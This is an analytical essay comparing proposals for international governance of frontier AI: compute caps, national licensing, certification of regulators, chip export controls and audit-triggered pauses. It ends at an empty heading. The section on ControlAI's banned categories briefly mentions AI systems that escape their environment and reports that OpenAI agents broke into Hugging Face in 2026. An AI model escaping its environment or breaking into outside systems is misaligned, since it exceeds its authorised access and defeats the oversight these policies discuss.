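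Miotti and Wasil describe 10^24 FLOP as "around the size of ChatGPT". They also cite GPT-4's high marks in professional exams, predictions by AI executives that human-level AI was a few years away, and Hans Moravec's 1998 forecast that computers would match the processing power of the human brain in the 2020s. These are reasons to be cautious, but they do not lead to 10^24 in particular. Moravec compared speeds, while the cap limits the total arithmetic in a training run, which a slow computer can also reach if it runs for long enough. *Taking control* also gets the trade-off backwards, warning that human-level AI could escape the limit if governments set the threshold "too low", when the danger is a threshold that is too high.

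The ban on possession would have immediately required OpenAI to stop offering GPT-4 and delete it, because the model was above the limit. It would now also apply to anyone who has downloaded DeepSeek-R1 or gpt-oss-120B. The draft makes no exception for existing models, but MIRI's later draft treaty does, as MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains.

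The counting rule would also need work. Article I defines FLOP as operations on 32-bit numbers, but developers mostly train large models with shorter numbers, which chips process much faster. Read literally, the treaty would leave out most of the arithmetic in a modern training run. A later conference could easily agree on a conversion rate, but until then a developer and an inspector could reach very different totals for the same run.

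Article II also bans human-level AI and superintelligence at any amount of compute. The ban would therefore still apply if someone found a much more efficient way to train a model, but enforcing it requires judging capabilities, which a compute threshold is meant to avoid. The treaty defines human-level AI as a system that performs at human level on "a wide variety of intellectual tasks". *Taking control* says that AI systems in 2023 already did so on "a variety of" such tasks, so a lawyer could have argued that the treaty banned GPT-4 under this definition as well as under the compute cap.

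### What a developer has to show

*Taking control* devotes more effort to criticising voluntary company policies than to any government's licensing plan. It criticises responsible scaling policies, in which a company promises to test its models for dangerous capabilities and tighten its safeguards as it finds them. Anthropic had published one that September. Miotti and Wasil object that under these policies a model counts as safe until a test shows it is dangerous, that nobody has a complete list of dangerous capabilities to test for, and that a company can drop its policy if it thinks a competitor is being reckless.

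They would reverse the burden of proof by requiring a developer in the middle band to provide affirmative evidence of safety, enough to convince a regulator that the risk of human extinction is acceptably low. The paper bases this approach on nuclear power, where the US regulator set a numerical limit on how much a reactor may add to nearby residents' cancer risk. An AI developer might show that it understands how its model reaches conclusions, that the model cannot deceive people on its own initiative, or that getting round the model's safeguards would cost more than, say, $100,000.

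Miotti and Wasil then concede that "AI experts do not know how to show affirmative safety". An honest regulator would therefore have to refuse every applicant, which would lower the cap to 10^21 FLOP. A regulator that approves mid-sized models anyway must be accepting something weaker, such as a general risk assessment. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) review such proposals in *International Agreements on AI Safety* and read Miotti and Wasil as settling for the weaker version in practice. They also quote the British AI institute's view that tests cannot yet certify that a model is safe.

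It would be odd for a regulator to demand proof that a model trained on one chip will not wipe out humanity. For most of the middle band, it is much simpler to argue that thousands of people have already used similar models without disaster. That argument gets weaker as training compute approaches 10^24 FLOP, and it fails if somebody finds a far better training method.

The treaty itself is less strict than *Taking control*. Article II, the part closest to a licence, requires a developer to show that it is "following appropriate regulations and safeguards", which is a test of conduct. It does not mention extinction risk or require approval before training starts. A state could arguably comply without licensing, by auditing developers afterwards, much as the EU does above 10^25 FLOP.

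### How the national devices reappear

Most of the tools in the American and European schemes have a counterpart in the treaty, but the treaty gives states many of the duties that those schemes place on companies.

| National device | Treaty counterpart | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Registration of a model or training run | Article V: each state reports how much advanced hardware it has in large concentrations, and where | The state files the report, which lists hardware and not training runs |
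| Licence to train | Article II: each state regulates models between 10^21 and 10^24 FLOP. *Taking control* would have an international body certify the national regulators | No evidence can win approval for a run above 10^24 FLOP |
| An official's power to update the threshold | Article III: states meet at least once a year to review it | Governments have to agree with each other |
| Emergency power to suspend a model | Article IV: each state must have a plan for halting training and withdrawing models, and must test it | An optional power becomes a duty |
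| A government's freedom to regulate further | Article XI: states may add stricter rules of their own | Very little |

Article V most resembles the cluster reports in Biden's executive order. The order set a threshold for which clusters had to be reported, but the treaty does not define a "large concentration" of hardware. A treaty threshold would have to be far lower than Biden's, because a site with 160 H100s, worth about $5 million, could reach 10^24 FLOP in ten weeks. To catch violations of the upper threshold, inspectors would need to know about sites some 600 times smaller than those the order covered, and to police the lower threshold they would need to know about single chips.

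States would also report on themselves. The article requires a system that lets others verify the declared sites and detect secret ones, but it leaves inspections for later, since states promise only to negotiate "in good faith" over letting independent evaluators in. Article VI also leaves the international enforcement agency to later negotiation. The cap would therefore bind members from the start, while outside checks might begin years later or never. Any two countries could bring the treaty into force, 60 days after the second ratified it. If both were small states with no AI industry, this would do little for safety.

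Biden's order and the EU's law let officials update the threshold as algorithms improve. A yearly conference is slower, and the draft has no voting rule, so one government with an ambitious AI company might be able to block a lower limit for years. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, two researchers quoted by Scholefield and colleagues, think thresholds may need revising as often as every couple of months. Article VI would eventually let the new agency adjust both thresholds, but it doesn't specify what happens if the agency and the conference disagree.

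The agency could also lift the ban if it had "compelling evidence" that it could build human-level AI safely. This would partly restore the licence for the largest training runs, since permission would again depend on evidence of safety. But the evidence would concern the general state of knowledge, and no single company could apply. *Taking control* would exempt one international laboratory from the ban, an exception that the treaty text does not contain.

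Article IV may be the most practical part of the draft. States would have to show that they could stop a training run "before or immediately after" it crossed the upper threshold. *Taking control* suggests a drill every few months. In one example, officials imagine that a new way of prompting ChatGPT has let users carry out dangerous cyberattacks, and they work with OpenAI to take it offline for a few minutes. The American government did something like this for real in June 2026, when its order to Anthropic led the company to switch off two models for everyone. Stopping a training run would be harder, because with 16,000 H100s officials would have only about 17 hours from the start of the run and would need to know about it in advance. Article V gives them a list of buildings, but they would need a registration rule like Biden's or the Center's to learn what a company planned to do inside.

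### One country first

The last part of *Taking control* sets out a timetable for getting from national rules to a treaty. First, one major country, probably the United States or the United Kingdom, would issue an order prohibiting training runs above a set number of FLOP. None of the senators' proposals contained such a cap.

That country would then build a way to enforce emergency measures. Developers would register all training above a threshold in a government database, and officials would have direct contact with the executives and researchers at each company. A small team would watch for danger and tell the company, or whoever supplied its chips, to stop. The paper puts the database after the cap, although a government that bans large training runs would want to know who is planning them. Miotti and Wasil thought the first step was manageable because only a few data centres were powerful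 enough for advanced AI. This was reasonable for frontier models, but 1,600 H100s can exceed a cap of 10^24 FLOP in a week.

Next, the first country would draft a treaty and present it at a second summit, six months after the one in Britain (three months, according to a table elsewhere in the paper). Within twelve months of the British summit, most of the major AI powers, including China, would have signed. Countries that joined would get technical expertise, and those that stayed out would face export controls on advanced chips and possibly sanctions.

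A year is very short, given that the EU needed more than three years to turn the Commission's draft AI Act into law even though its members already share a parliament and a court. Miotti and Wasil were working from forecasts that highly dangerous systems could arrive in two to five years, so a realistic diplomatic schedule might have seemed too slow to be useful. They also cited a YouGov poll, commissioned by ControlAI, in which 78% of British respondents wanted a "global watchdog" for powerful AI. But respondents could easily support a watchdog and still not want their government to take away GPT-4.

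In this plan, a national cap is the model for the global cap, and each country would run its own licensing system beneath it. The timetable also complicates the idea that treaties copied earlier national licensing.

### What governments did instead

No country took the first step. Biden signed his executive order on AI two days before the summit opened. The order resembled the registration database in the second step, but its threshold was a hundred times the proposed cap, and it gave officials no power to stop a training run.

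At Bletchley Park, 28 governments signed a declaration that the most capable AI models have the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm", according to the law and security site Lawfare. Before the summit, *Taking control* had said that an "adequate" summit would acknowledge the risk of extinction and agree in principle to limit the scaling of AI models. An "excellent" one would commit governments to concrete limits and an end to the race for human-level AI. The declaration fell short of "adequate", though getting China and the United States to sign the same text about catastrophic harm was some progress.

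The second summit took place about six months later, in Seoul in May 2024, with no cap on the agenda. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, asked the governments attending to agree that models trained with 10^25 FLOP or more were high-risk and needed regulation, and to prohibit AI agents capable of long-term planning until they were proven safe. The summit's best-known result was a set of voluntary promises by companies to test their models and publish safety policies. Miotti and Wasil had argued over several pages that such promises were inadequate.

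Under the drafts' schedule, the major powers would have been about to sign the treaty in September 2024. That month, Fortune (2024) reported that three winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, had joined other leading scientists in an open letter asking governments to work together on safeguards. *Western Powers Sign AI Treaty*, a newsletter article, reports that the United States, Britain and the EU signed a legally binding AI treaty the same month. That treaty was the Council of Europe's convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law, which does not limit training compute.

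Calls for a stronger treaty continued, with longer deadlines. eWeek's *200 Experts Demand Global AI Red Lines by 2026* describes an open letter suggesting that governments agree on prohibited uses and behaviours by 2026 and eventually negotiate a binding treaty. Neither the United States nor Britain, the two countries Miotti and Wasil hoped would go first, had a national compute cap by early December 2026.

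### Tolga Bilge's treaty

Miotti and Wasil cite an earlier proposal of this kind as one of their sources, Tolga Bilge's blueprint for a Treaty on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cooperation. Bilge's treaty would set up an international commission to run the agreement. Scholefield and colleagues report that a joint international laboratory would develop any model above 10^23 FLOP, and that nobody, including the laboratory, could exceed 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP.

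The absolute ceiling in Bilge's plan, which the company in the example would need about two and a half weeks to reach, is 25 times higher than the one in Miotti and Wasil's treaty. But Bilge's plan would stop companies at 10^23 FLOP, which 160 H100s can perform in a week. Miotti and Wasil would allow ten times as much to a developer with suitable safeguards, though their regulation begins at a hundredth of Bilge's limit for companies.

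Between 10^21 and 10^24 FLOP, Miotti and Wasil would let a regulator weigh what each developer had done to make its model safe. A company's evidence matters less under Bilge's plan, because its main division, at 10^23 FLOP, is based on who is doing the training. This removes the problem of lenient national regulators, since none would have to judge the most powerful models. But it also asks governments to hand their most valuable AI research to a body they do not control, which the United States and China would probably find harder to accept than regulating their own companies.

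Both plans are much stricter than the national rules. Scholefield and colleagues found in their review that the thresholds in proposed international agreements generally start lower than those in the EU's law, Biden's order and California's SB 1047. The least strict proposal they list, from the campaign group PauseAI, sets its threshold at 10^25 FLOP, the same as the EU's. The thresholds differ because the EU and Biden wanted to be told about the few largest models, while a cap has to leave a safety margin.

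### Who borrowed from whom

Many of the national schemes came too late to be a source for the treaty. The Center for AI Policy's model bill and the framework by Romney's group date from April 2024, and Romney's bill followed that December. The EU's negotiators settled on compute tiers in December 2023. The only US Senate licensing plan that could have influenced the two papers was the Blumenthal-Hawley framework, published on 8 September 2023.

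Neither paper cites it or any American licensing bill. They also don't cite *Frontier AI Regulation*, the white paper by Anderljung and colleagues that made the fullest case for licensing in July 2023. They do cite testimony from a Senate hearing that month, held by the subcommittee that Blumenthal and Hawley led, in which Yoshua Bengio, a prominent AI researcher, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned about how soon dangerous systems might arrive.

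The treaty paper names its sources as the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, the Chemical Weapons Convention and Bilge's blueprint. Its wording clearly draws on the nuclear treaty. Article XI, which protects stricter national rules, begins "Nothing in this Treaty affects the right of any State", and the 1968 treaty uses almost the same words to protect regional agreements that ban nuclear weapons. The promise to negotiate an end to the AI arms race follows the nuclear powers' promise to negotiate an end to theirs. As in the nuclear treaty, a state may withdraw if "extraordinary events" threaten its supreme interests, though it would have to give six months' notice instead of three. Article XI therefore came from arms control, and its similarity to an ordinary national power to regulate further is coincidental.

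Miotti and Wasil could have absorbed ideas about licensing without citing their sources. Their treaty's clause on settling disputes closely matches one in the 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which also seems to have inspired the title, but their reference list does not include that treaty.

A connection through people is better supported. The Center for AI Policy was already promoting a licensing law when the treaty was drafted. *Introducing the Center for AI Policy (& we're hiring!)* (Larsen 2023) announced on 28 August that the Center had proposed a federal authority to monitor hardware and license advanced AI systems. Its plan that month also included strict liability, which would make developers pay for harm even if they had been careful. A funding appeal by the Center names Wasil among its volunteers, so he very likely knew the domestic proposal when he worked on the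 treaty. The proposal's monitoring and licensing reappear in the treaty in some form.

But the two projects disagreed about the ban. Thomas Larsen, who ran the Center for AI Policy at the time, wrote that September that he was "not advocating for a pause right now". His *Policy ideas for mitigating AI risk* (Larsen, 2023), which he presented as his personal opinion, argued that a pause would help only if governments used it to build institutions that would reduce the risk afterwards. The Center also welcomed the senators' plan. Its *Strengths of Hawley and Blumenthal's Framework* endorsed licences for models like GPT-4, so companies could go on building them if they met the conditions, whereas Miotti and Wasil's treaty would have banned GPT-4.

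The reasoning behind the thresholds also differed. In an online exchange, Larsen explained that the Center had set its early threshold just above the performance of Llama 2, Meta's open model, which scored 68.9% on a broad knowledge test. Anyone could already download Llama 2, so restricting weaker models would achieve little. The Center therefore started from what was already public, while Miotti and Wasil started from how close they thought human-level AI was. The Center's 2024 bill used the same 10^24 FLOP as the treaty's ban. If one took the number from the other, the bill took it from the treaty.

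Nuclear regulation accounts for much of the remaining similarity. Altman proposed an international agency like the IAEA at the same Senate hearing where he asked for licences, and *Taking control* borrowed its burden of proof from the American rules for nuclear reactors. Some researchers also worked on both national and international proposals. Gillian Hadfield, who proposed a national registry in July 2023, and Joslyn Barnhart, who helped write *Frontier AI Regulation*, both co-wrote a paper on international AI institutions that the treaty cites. Someone who knew this literature could have written the treaty without reading the American bills.

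The clearest direct link is between two treaty drafts, since Miotti and Wasil name Bilge's blueprint as a source, while the national schemes are only parallels. MIRI's 2025 draft also has a monitored range below a ban at 10^24 FLOP, although its lower threshold is 10^22. By then, its drafters were also citing the licensing literature.

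## Could an international body certify national licensing regimes instead of setting a cap?

Miotti and Wasil's proposed treaty would forbid any training run above 10^24 FLOP. About two months before they published it, *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) had suggested letting governments license runs of that size under a system called jurisdictional certification. States would create an International AI Organization (IAIO) to certify that each country's rules and regulator meet a common standard. The IAIO would not license companies or training runs itself.

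Of the international plans of 2023, the one by Trager and colleagues follows national licensing most closely. They describe it as extending "a standards, licensing, and liability regime to the global level", and they cite the Anderljung white paper, which Miotti and Wasil left out. But in August 2023 no country had a licensing law for frontier AI that the plan could extend. Trager and colleagues assumed that the leading AI countries would soon adopt licensing "or a close substitute". By late 2026 neither the United States, Britain nor the EU had done so, and an IAIO founded today would have very little to certify.

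### What the organisation would inspect

The International AI Organization would check whether a country had written the international standard into its law and whether its regulator could enforce it. As a model for assessing enforcement, Trager and colleagues point to the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the intergovernmental body that fights money laundering, which grades countries on 11 practical outcomes as well as on their laws. A country with a strong AI law but a regulator too small to enforce it would presumably fail.

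The standard could take many forms. The version the paper sketches has three licences:

- **Models.** A developer would need a licence to train and deploy a model above a set amount of compute, for example 10^24 FLOP. It would describe the training procedure, data and hardware in advance, and it or an outside evaluator would assess the risks. The regulator would be able to check that the run really used the declared hardware.
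- **Companies.** A firm that trains models above a certain size would need its own licence, which would depend on its security and its record of following the rules.
- **Data centres.** An operator with more than, say, 1,000 data-centre chips would have to account for all of them, report customers who train frontier models, and turn away unlicensed firms and projects.

The two example thresholds, 1,000 H100s for a data-centre licence and 10^24 FLOP for a model licence, are fairly consistent, since that many chips can do that much computation in under twelve days. An operator with 900 chips could do the same work in about 13 days without a data-centre licence, though the developer would still need a licence for the model.

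OpenAI would have had to delete GPT-4 under Miotti and Wasil's ban, which begins at the same 10^24 FLOP, but could have applied for a licence under Trager's plan.

### Trade as the penalty

The IAIO would have no power to punish anyone, so its members would pass laws against importing goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries. A company in an uncertified country could not sell its chatbot in member countries, and a car maker that used the chatbot to design its cars might have trouble exporting them there. Members could also refuse to sell advanced chips to uncertified countries, but the plan does not require this.

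In a stricter version, a state would have to adopt these trade bans before it could get its own certificate. Governments usually hesitate to punish a country that breaks an agreement, because punishment also hurts the country imposing it and each government hopes another will act. Under this version, the ban would already be law in every member state, so a government that wanted to spare a friendly country would have to change the law. Trager and colleagues admit that this version would take more political will to launch. If one of the largest markets left, others might follow until only the weaker version, or nothing, remained.

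The import ban looks harder to enforce than the paper's comparisons with other industries suggest. Airport officials can stop an aircraft when it lands, but customs officers can't tell by looking at a piece of software whether a programmer wrote it with an uncertified model. Trager and colleagues accept that software is harder to control than physical goods and expect that export-control methods will have to evolve. The ban would work best against AI products that companies sell openly under their own names. It would not affect a company or government that trained a dangerous model for its own use and sold nothing abroad.

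### Aircraft, ships and dirty money

The closest precedent is the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency that audits how well each country oversees its airlines and publishes the results. It leaves enforcement to governments. If the US Federal Aviation Administration finds that a country's oversight falls short of ICAO standards, it can stop that country's airlines from flying to the United States. The International Maritime Organization also audits states, and ships registered in a state that fails its audit risk delays, inspections or refusal at foreign ports. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) puts countries with weak controls on money laundering on a "grey" or "black" list.

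Trager and colleagues offer two figures as evidence that such systems work. Civil aviation accidents fell from 41 in 1944, when governments founded the ICAO, to 23 in 2019, while passenger numbers grew many thousandfold. Compliance with the FATF's recommendations rose from 36% in 2012 to 76% in 2022. Better aircraft must explain a good part of the first figure. The second shows that governments adopted the rules, but they concede that the amount of money laundering this prevented is hard to measure. The precedents are therefore better evidence that states will change their laws to keep market access than that the new laws make people safer.

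When 52 governments negotiated ICAO's founding convention in about a month in 1944, engineers already knew a great deal about why aircraft crashed. AI regulators, by contrast, would be writing standards while researchers still disagreed about what makes a model safe. Trager and colleagues propose settling the organisation's structure first, within six months of a summit, and developing the standards separately.

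The precedents are more encouraging for poorer countries. After an ICAO audit of the Kyrgyz Republic in 2016, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States helped train its officials. The IAIO could go further and monitor AI companies on behalf of a state that could not afford its own technical staff, though the state would still have to impose any penalties itself.

### Keeping secrets at home

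Trager and colleagues proposed certifying states partly to reduce the risk of spying. An international inspector who examined OpenAI's models could learn how to build them, and some governments might join the IAIO to get that knowledge. If American officials examined American companies, the IAIO would only need to check that those officials did their job properly.

Some secrets might leak through the standards themselves. Suppose a company finds a way to train a model with a tenth of the usual compute. A threshold of 10^24 FLOP would then be too high, but the IAIO would not know this unless someone told it about the discovery. Its staff might detect the improvement, though not the method, by comparing models' test scores with their training compute. A state could also recommend a lower threshold without explaining why, much as governments pass intelligence to the IAEA's nuclear inspectors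 without naming their sources. Other members might reasonably hesitate to accept a burdensome rule without an explanation.

### Belfield and the supply of chips

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, by the Cambridge researcher Haydn Belfield, makes the penalty more direct. It describes four institutions that would all use access to advanced chips as an incentive. The paper is dated September 2024 and appeared online in July 2025.

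Belfield's plan starts with national regulation. Developers would notify their government of training runs above a threshold, which he puts at 10^26 FLOP and expects to rise. Later they would have to submit a risk assessment before training, and eventually they might need the regulator's approval, as companies already do for rocket launches and some high-risk biological experiments. This licence to train would build on an existing American reporting duty, which ended four months after he wrote, when Trump revoked Biden's order.

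Belfield proposes an International AI Agency that would harmonise national rules and grow out of the network of government AI safety institutes and the summits that began at Bletchley Park. Trager's organisation would mostly examine regulators, whereas Belfield's agency would also monitor particular companies and data centres, as the IAEA does with nuclear plants. Belfield calls this difference a matter of degree. He expects inspections to come late, because governments agreed the IAEA's model inspection rules more than a decade after founding it.

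The Secure Chips Agreement, his third institution, would enforce the agency's findings. He models it on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, whose members may not export nuclear material to states outside IAEA safeguards. Members of the chip agreement would refuse to export large quantities of the most advanced chips to any state the agency had not found compliant.

Belfield argues that chips are easier to control than nuclear equipment. Each item on the main nuclear export-control list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making an AI chip depend on one to three companies. Reports from six companies would be enough to start a register of chip owners. A state could not escape controls by stockpiling, because chips go out of date quickly and a developer has to keep buying new ones to stay at the frontier.

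This makes a chip ban a stronger threat than Trager's import ban for a state that wants to train its own models. The threat depends on a few allied countries controlling the chip supply, and in 2023 Nvidia's chief scientist denied that any country controlled it. A ban also encourages smuggling and gives other countries a reason to build their own chip industries. Belfield replies that existing export controls create both incentives, and that most assessments find little smuggling.

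China would probably not be a member of the agency. Belfield cites its rivalry with the United States, its objection to export controls and American fears of espionage, and he expects the members to be US allies. That might produce a well-regulated group of friendly countries, but China, the second-largest AI power, would have no duty to follow the standard.

Belfield's fourth institution is a joint project in which the United States, its allies and their companies would carry out the largest training runs. He estimates that GPT-4 took 2 × 10^25 FLOP and thinks a run 10,000 times larger could be possible by 2030. That run would be 200,000 times Miotti and Wasil's limit. Belfield wants governments to supervise such runs, and his agency would promote AI as well as make it safe.

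### A state that wants chips

Suppose a state with no AI law wants to import 16,000 advanced chips, about as fast as the H100s in the earlier example, and rent them to developers. Trager's plan and Belfield's would impose different requirements on the state.

Under Trager's plan, the state would first pass a law creating the three licences. Its data centre would be 16 times the size at which an operator needs a licence. A customer who rented the whole site would cross 10^24 FLOP in about 17 hours, so nearly every serious training job would need a licence too. The state would then set up a regulator or ask the IAIO to monitor its companies, and under the stricter version it would ban AI goods from uncertified countries. Finally, IAIO inspectors would examine the law and the state's ability to enforce it.

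Exporters might still refuse to sell chips to the state after it was certified. Trager and colleagues say that certification would probably be a "necessary, but not a sufficient, condition" for buying them, because exporting governments have other concerns, such as the possibility that the buyer would pass the chips to a rival. If the exporters had not adopted the optional chip controls, however, the state could buy all 16,000 without passing any law. It would face a penalty only when its companies tried to sell AI products to members.

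Under Belfield's plan, the state would need the agency's approval to import the chips. It would also have to commit to the agency's safeguards and pass a law requiring developers to report runs above 10^26 FLOP, protect their models against theft and, in the later stages, get approval before training. A customer would need the whole data centre for about ten weeks to reach that threshold, so the law would cover far fewer training runs than it would under Trager's plan.

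The agency would watch the data centre more closely. The state would register the chips and let auditors check that none were missing. In time, the chips' response time to a signal might be used to confirm their location, or the chips might slow down unless they received regular authorisation. That would give the exporters some control after delivery. If the state stopped enforcing its law, it could not buy new chips until the agency was satisfied again.

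A country that wants to build AI but cannot make chips would find Belfield's bargain hard to refuse. He names the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia as large buyers that might resent it, and he expects some governments to see it as a rule that lets a few countries keep a technology from the rest. He fairly answers that, compared with today's export controls, a state that the United States now refuses for political reasons would at least know what it had to do to qualify.

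Either plan could produce a regulator that exists only to satisfy the certifier. The state could pass a model law, hire competent staff and then approve every application, because each customer pays rent. The certifier would have to notice that the approvals were too generous, which is much harder than noticing that a state has no licensing office.

### Audits that can lead to a pause

In March 2025, Scholefield and colleagues reviewed the earlier plans and proposed a treaty under which a network of national AI safety institutes would choose a compute threshold and audit every model above it. The institutes would examine models at agreed intervals during training, with access to their inner workings. Accredited private auditors would check each developer's security and management.

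If the institutes judged that a model posed an unacceptable risk, the member states would have to ensure that its development paused. The treaty would cover military models too, and would not exempt an international laboratory. The paper sets no figure for the threshold and leaves the institutes to revise it.

This comes closer than Trager's or Belfield's plan to giving foreign experts a say over a particular training run. But the treaty has two standards that could conflict. The institutes "should be convinced" that a model poses no unacceptable risk, yet states need to pause it only when the institutes determine that it does. If the institutes are unsure, the first standard favours stopping and the second favours continuing. They would be unsure about many of the most advanced models, since tests cannot yet certify a system as safe.

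The treaty also does not settle whose judgement counts when institutes disagree. Scholefield and colleagues expect that institutes may be able to examine the most sensitive models only in their own countries, and would need to accept each other's results. American and Chinese experts would then each judge their own country's models. In early 2025 China had no official institute, although several Chinese organisations did similar work. Scholefield and colleagues think the treaty can be effective only if both countries take part.

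### Weak standards and generous approvals

Certification would be easier to start than a cap. Governments could use the regulators they have or were already planning, and would not need to let a world agency inspect their leading companies. Trager and colleagues think a small group of states could begin and others could join later, perhaps without a treaty. A partial system would also be useful, since a country that improves its protection against theft is safer even if its neighbour does not. A cap that binds only some of the leading countries, by contrast, gives those countries a reason to abandon it as the others move ahead.

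The standard would have to satisfy the states it is supposed to restrain. Trager and colleagues suggest giving the countries with the most advanced AI a larger say on the governing board, as the IAEA does for countries with advanced nuclear technology. These countries might not join otherwise, but they also have the most to lose from a strict standard. The penalties would also be uneven. Members could cut off a small country with little harm to themselves, but failing the United States would mean giving up American AI, which could make inspectors reluctant to do it.

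Even a good certification standard would not limit the size of training runs. A regulator certified as competent could still approve a run ten times larger than any before it. Scher and colleagues' objection to licensing applies even more strongly to certification, because if they are right that nobody knows how to align advanced AI, the IAIO would be certifying officials in a skill that nobody has. For weaker models, whose safeguards an examiner can check, certification would still do more than a cap.

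A cap is also easier for outsiders to check than a licensing regime, because inspectors can count chips. An inspector who thought a regulator should have refused a licence would have to persuade other governments to reject an expert judgement, probably using evidence that the regulator's own government wants to keep secret.

The largest gap in Trager's plan is that it excludes AI built under a state's direct authority for military or intelligence purposes. Trager and his co-authors left it out because private companies were building most of the leading models and arms control is slow. They hoped that civilian rules would become a test bed for military ones. Many national AI laws also leave out defence. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) describes such exemptions as common and notes that governments often do not publish the rules that apply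 instead. A state could therefore move a controversial training run to its defence ministry and keep its certificate. Miotti and Wasil's ban covers armies, although inspectors would struggle to verify their compliance too.

### Scientists' support for registration

Some leading scientists have endorsed both registration and certification. In October 2023, participants in the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between senior Western and Chinese researchers, called for compulsory registration of models above a capability threshold. In Beijing in March 2024, participants asked governments to register models and training runs above compute or capability thresholds. They also recommended making a country's access to global markets depend on an international audit of its AI rules, which is very close to Trager's plan. In Venice that September, participants included registration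 among the duties that national safety authorities should adopt together. The scientists spoke for themselves, so the Chinese signatures are weak evidence of what the Chinese government would accept.

None of the three statements proposed a numerical limit on training compute. The Beijing statement set "red lines" that no AI system should cross, such as copying or improving itself without human approval, and a certified regulator would have to refuse to license any model that crossed one. States could write a compute limit into the common standard in the same way, and inspectors would then check whether any regulator had licensed a run above it. Trager and colleagues mention a strict compute cap in a footnote as a tool national regulators might use, but their sketch of the IAIO's standard does not include one.

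## How did the plans of 2024 and 2025 combine national licences with a global ceiling?

Under certification, a competent regulator could approve a training run of any size, while the 2023 treaty drafts would have banned models that companies were already selling. Three plans published between October 2024 and November 2025 tried to combine the two approaches. Officials would register, license or monitor medium-sized training runs, and no country would allow any run above a ceiling. The advocacy group ControlAI and the physicist Anthony Aguirre proposed a ceiling of 10^27 FLOP, and MIRI proposed 10^24.

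### ControlAI's three licences

ControlAI, with which Miotti and Wasil had worked, published *A Narrow Path* in October 2024. *2025 AI Action Plan Comments* (2025), which ControlAI wrote for the US government, calls it the group's "comprehensive policy proposal". In the plan's first phase, countries would pass their own laws to stop anyone building AI that people cannot control, which ControlAI thinks could hold off superintelligence for 20 years. In the second, international institutions would keep those laws from collapsing under rivalry between states. In the third, scientists would work out how to build powerful AI that stays under human control.

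In 2025 ControlAI turned the national phase into a short brief for legislators, *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, with versions for the United States, the United Kingdom and any other country. All three versions propose the same licences:

- **Training.** A developer needs a licence for any run above 10^25 FLOP. It must explain how it will reduce the risks and how it would shut down a system that became too dangerous.
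- **Compute.** Cloud companies and data centres need a licence above 10^17 FLOP/s. They must track their chips and check who their customers are.
- **Applications.** A company that builds a product on a licensed model needs its own licence. Approval is automatic if the product does not make the model significantly more capable.

The EU also uses 10^25 FLOP as its threshold, but a developer that crosses it has to notify officials and manage the model's risks, not get permission. The compute licence would begin at about 100 H100s, which cost around $3 million, so it would cover some university clusters as well as cloud companies. The application licence would cover far more firms than the other two, though automatic approval would make it little more than registration for most of them.

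LawAI, a legal research group, proposes licences for hardware, for creating frontier systems and for distributing them. The Center for AI Policy's model bill and Trager and colleagues' plan had already divided licensing in similar ways. LawAI warns that Congress might take years to pass a licensing law, so the government would have to rely on existing powers in the meantime.

ControlAI's briefs do not mention a compute ceiling. Instead, they list four kinds of AI that the regulator would prohibit at any size:

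- systems that surpass human intelligence in general tasks
- systems for which nobody can make a convincing safety case
- systems that escape their assigned environment, or reach outside networks in ways the regulator considers unsafe
- systems that improve or develop other AI systems

The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in 2026 would have violated the rule on escape. The rule on AI improving AI would be much harder to apply. Companies already use models to write part of their code, so a strict reading would ban ordinary work, while a loose reading might not cover the automated research that worries ControlAI.

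### The same brief for every country

The versions differ mostly in who would regulate. In the United States, a commission modelled on the Securities and Exchange Commission would run an independent agency, with its seats split roughly evenly between the parties. Fees from AI companies could pay for the agency, as drug companies' fees help pay for the Food and Drug Administration. ControlAI's British version would give the powers to the existing AI Security Institute, under the technology department. In its version for other countries, ControlAI adds that the regulator could revoke a developer's licences, delete its systems and prosecute it.

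The American text seems to have been adapted in a hurry. Its rule on safety cases forbids systems "unless a robust safety case cannot be made", which would allow only systems for which no such case can be made. The British version states the rule correctly.

A treaty would be easier to negotiate if every country used the same text. If the United States, Britain and Japan all passed ControlAI's brief, they would already agree on what counts as a large training run and a large data centre. A company could not avoid the licence by moving from one of these countries to another. The three governments would then need to add a ceiling, inspectors and a way to settle disputes.

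However, the briefs include none of those additions. They do not require a regulator to share information with its foreign counterparts, recognise their decisions or admit inspectors. The regulators would also judge applications separately, so a developer might still look for the most generous regulator. The treaty plan is in *A Narrow Path*, and a legislator could pass the brief without knowing about that plan.

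ControlAI also changed its first step. In 2023 Miotti and Wasil wanted one major country to begin by banning training runs above a fixed size. By 2025 ControlAI wanted countries to begin with a licence, and it left the size ban out of the bill it offered to national legislators.

### Why did the ceiling rise?

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares the thresholds in eight proposals for international agreements on AI. It lists a ban above 10^27 FLOP for the April 2025 edition of *A Narrow Path*, whose lead author is Miotti. That is a thousand times the ceiling of 10^24 FLOP in his 2023 treaty, written about a year and a half earlier.

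The most likely reason is that the lower ceiling had become much harder to defend. Miotti and Wasil chose 10^24 as roughly the size of ChatGPT, and by 2025 anyone could download models trained with more compute. A ceiling of 10^24 would also leave nothing for ControlAI's training licence to cover, since the licence begins at 10^25. A ceiling of 10^27 was above every model in existence, according to Aguirre, who chose the same figure, so governments could adopt it without asking any company to delete a product.

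These are good reasons to think more governments would accept the higher figure, but they do not show that it is safer. Better algorithms let developers build a more capable model with the same compute, so a ceiling based only on danger would probably have fallen.

MIRI dealt with the same problem by keeping the ceiling at 10^24 and exempting existing models.

Of the eight proposals for an international agreement that Koopmanschap and Barten review, only *A Narrow Path* and Aguirre's essay would require developers or users to hold licences. Four, including those two and MIRI's draft, would require an authority to approve training runs in advance.

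### Aguirre's register and cap

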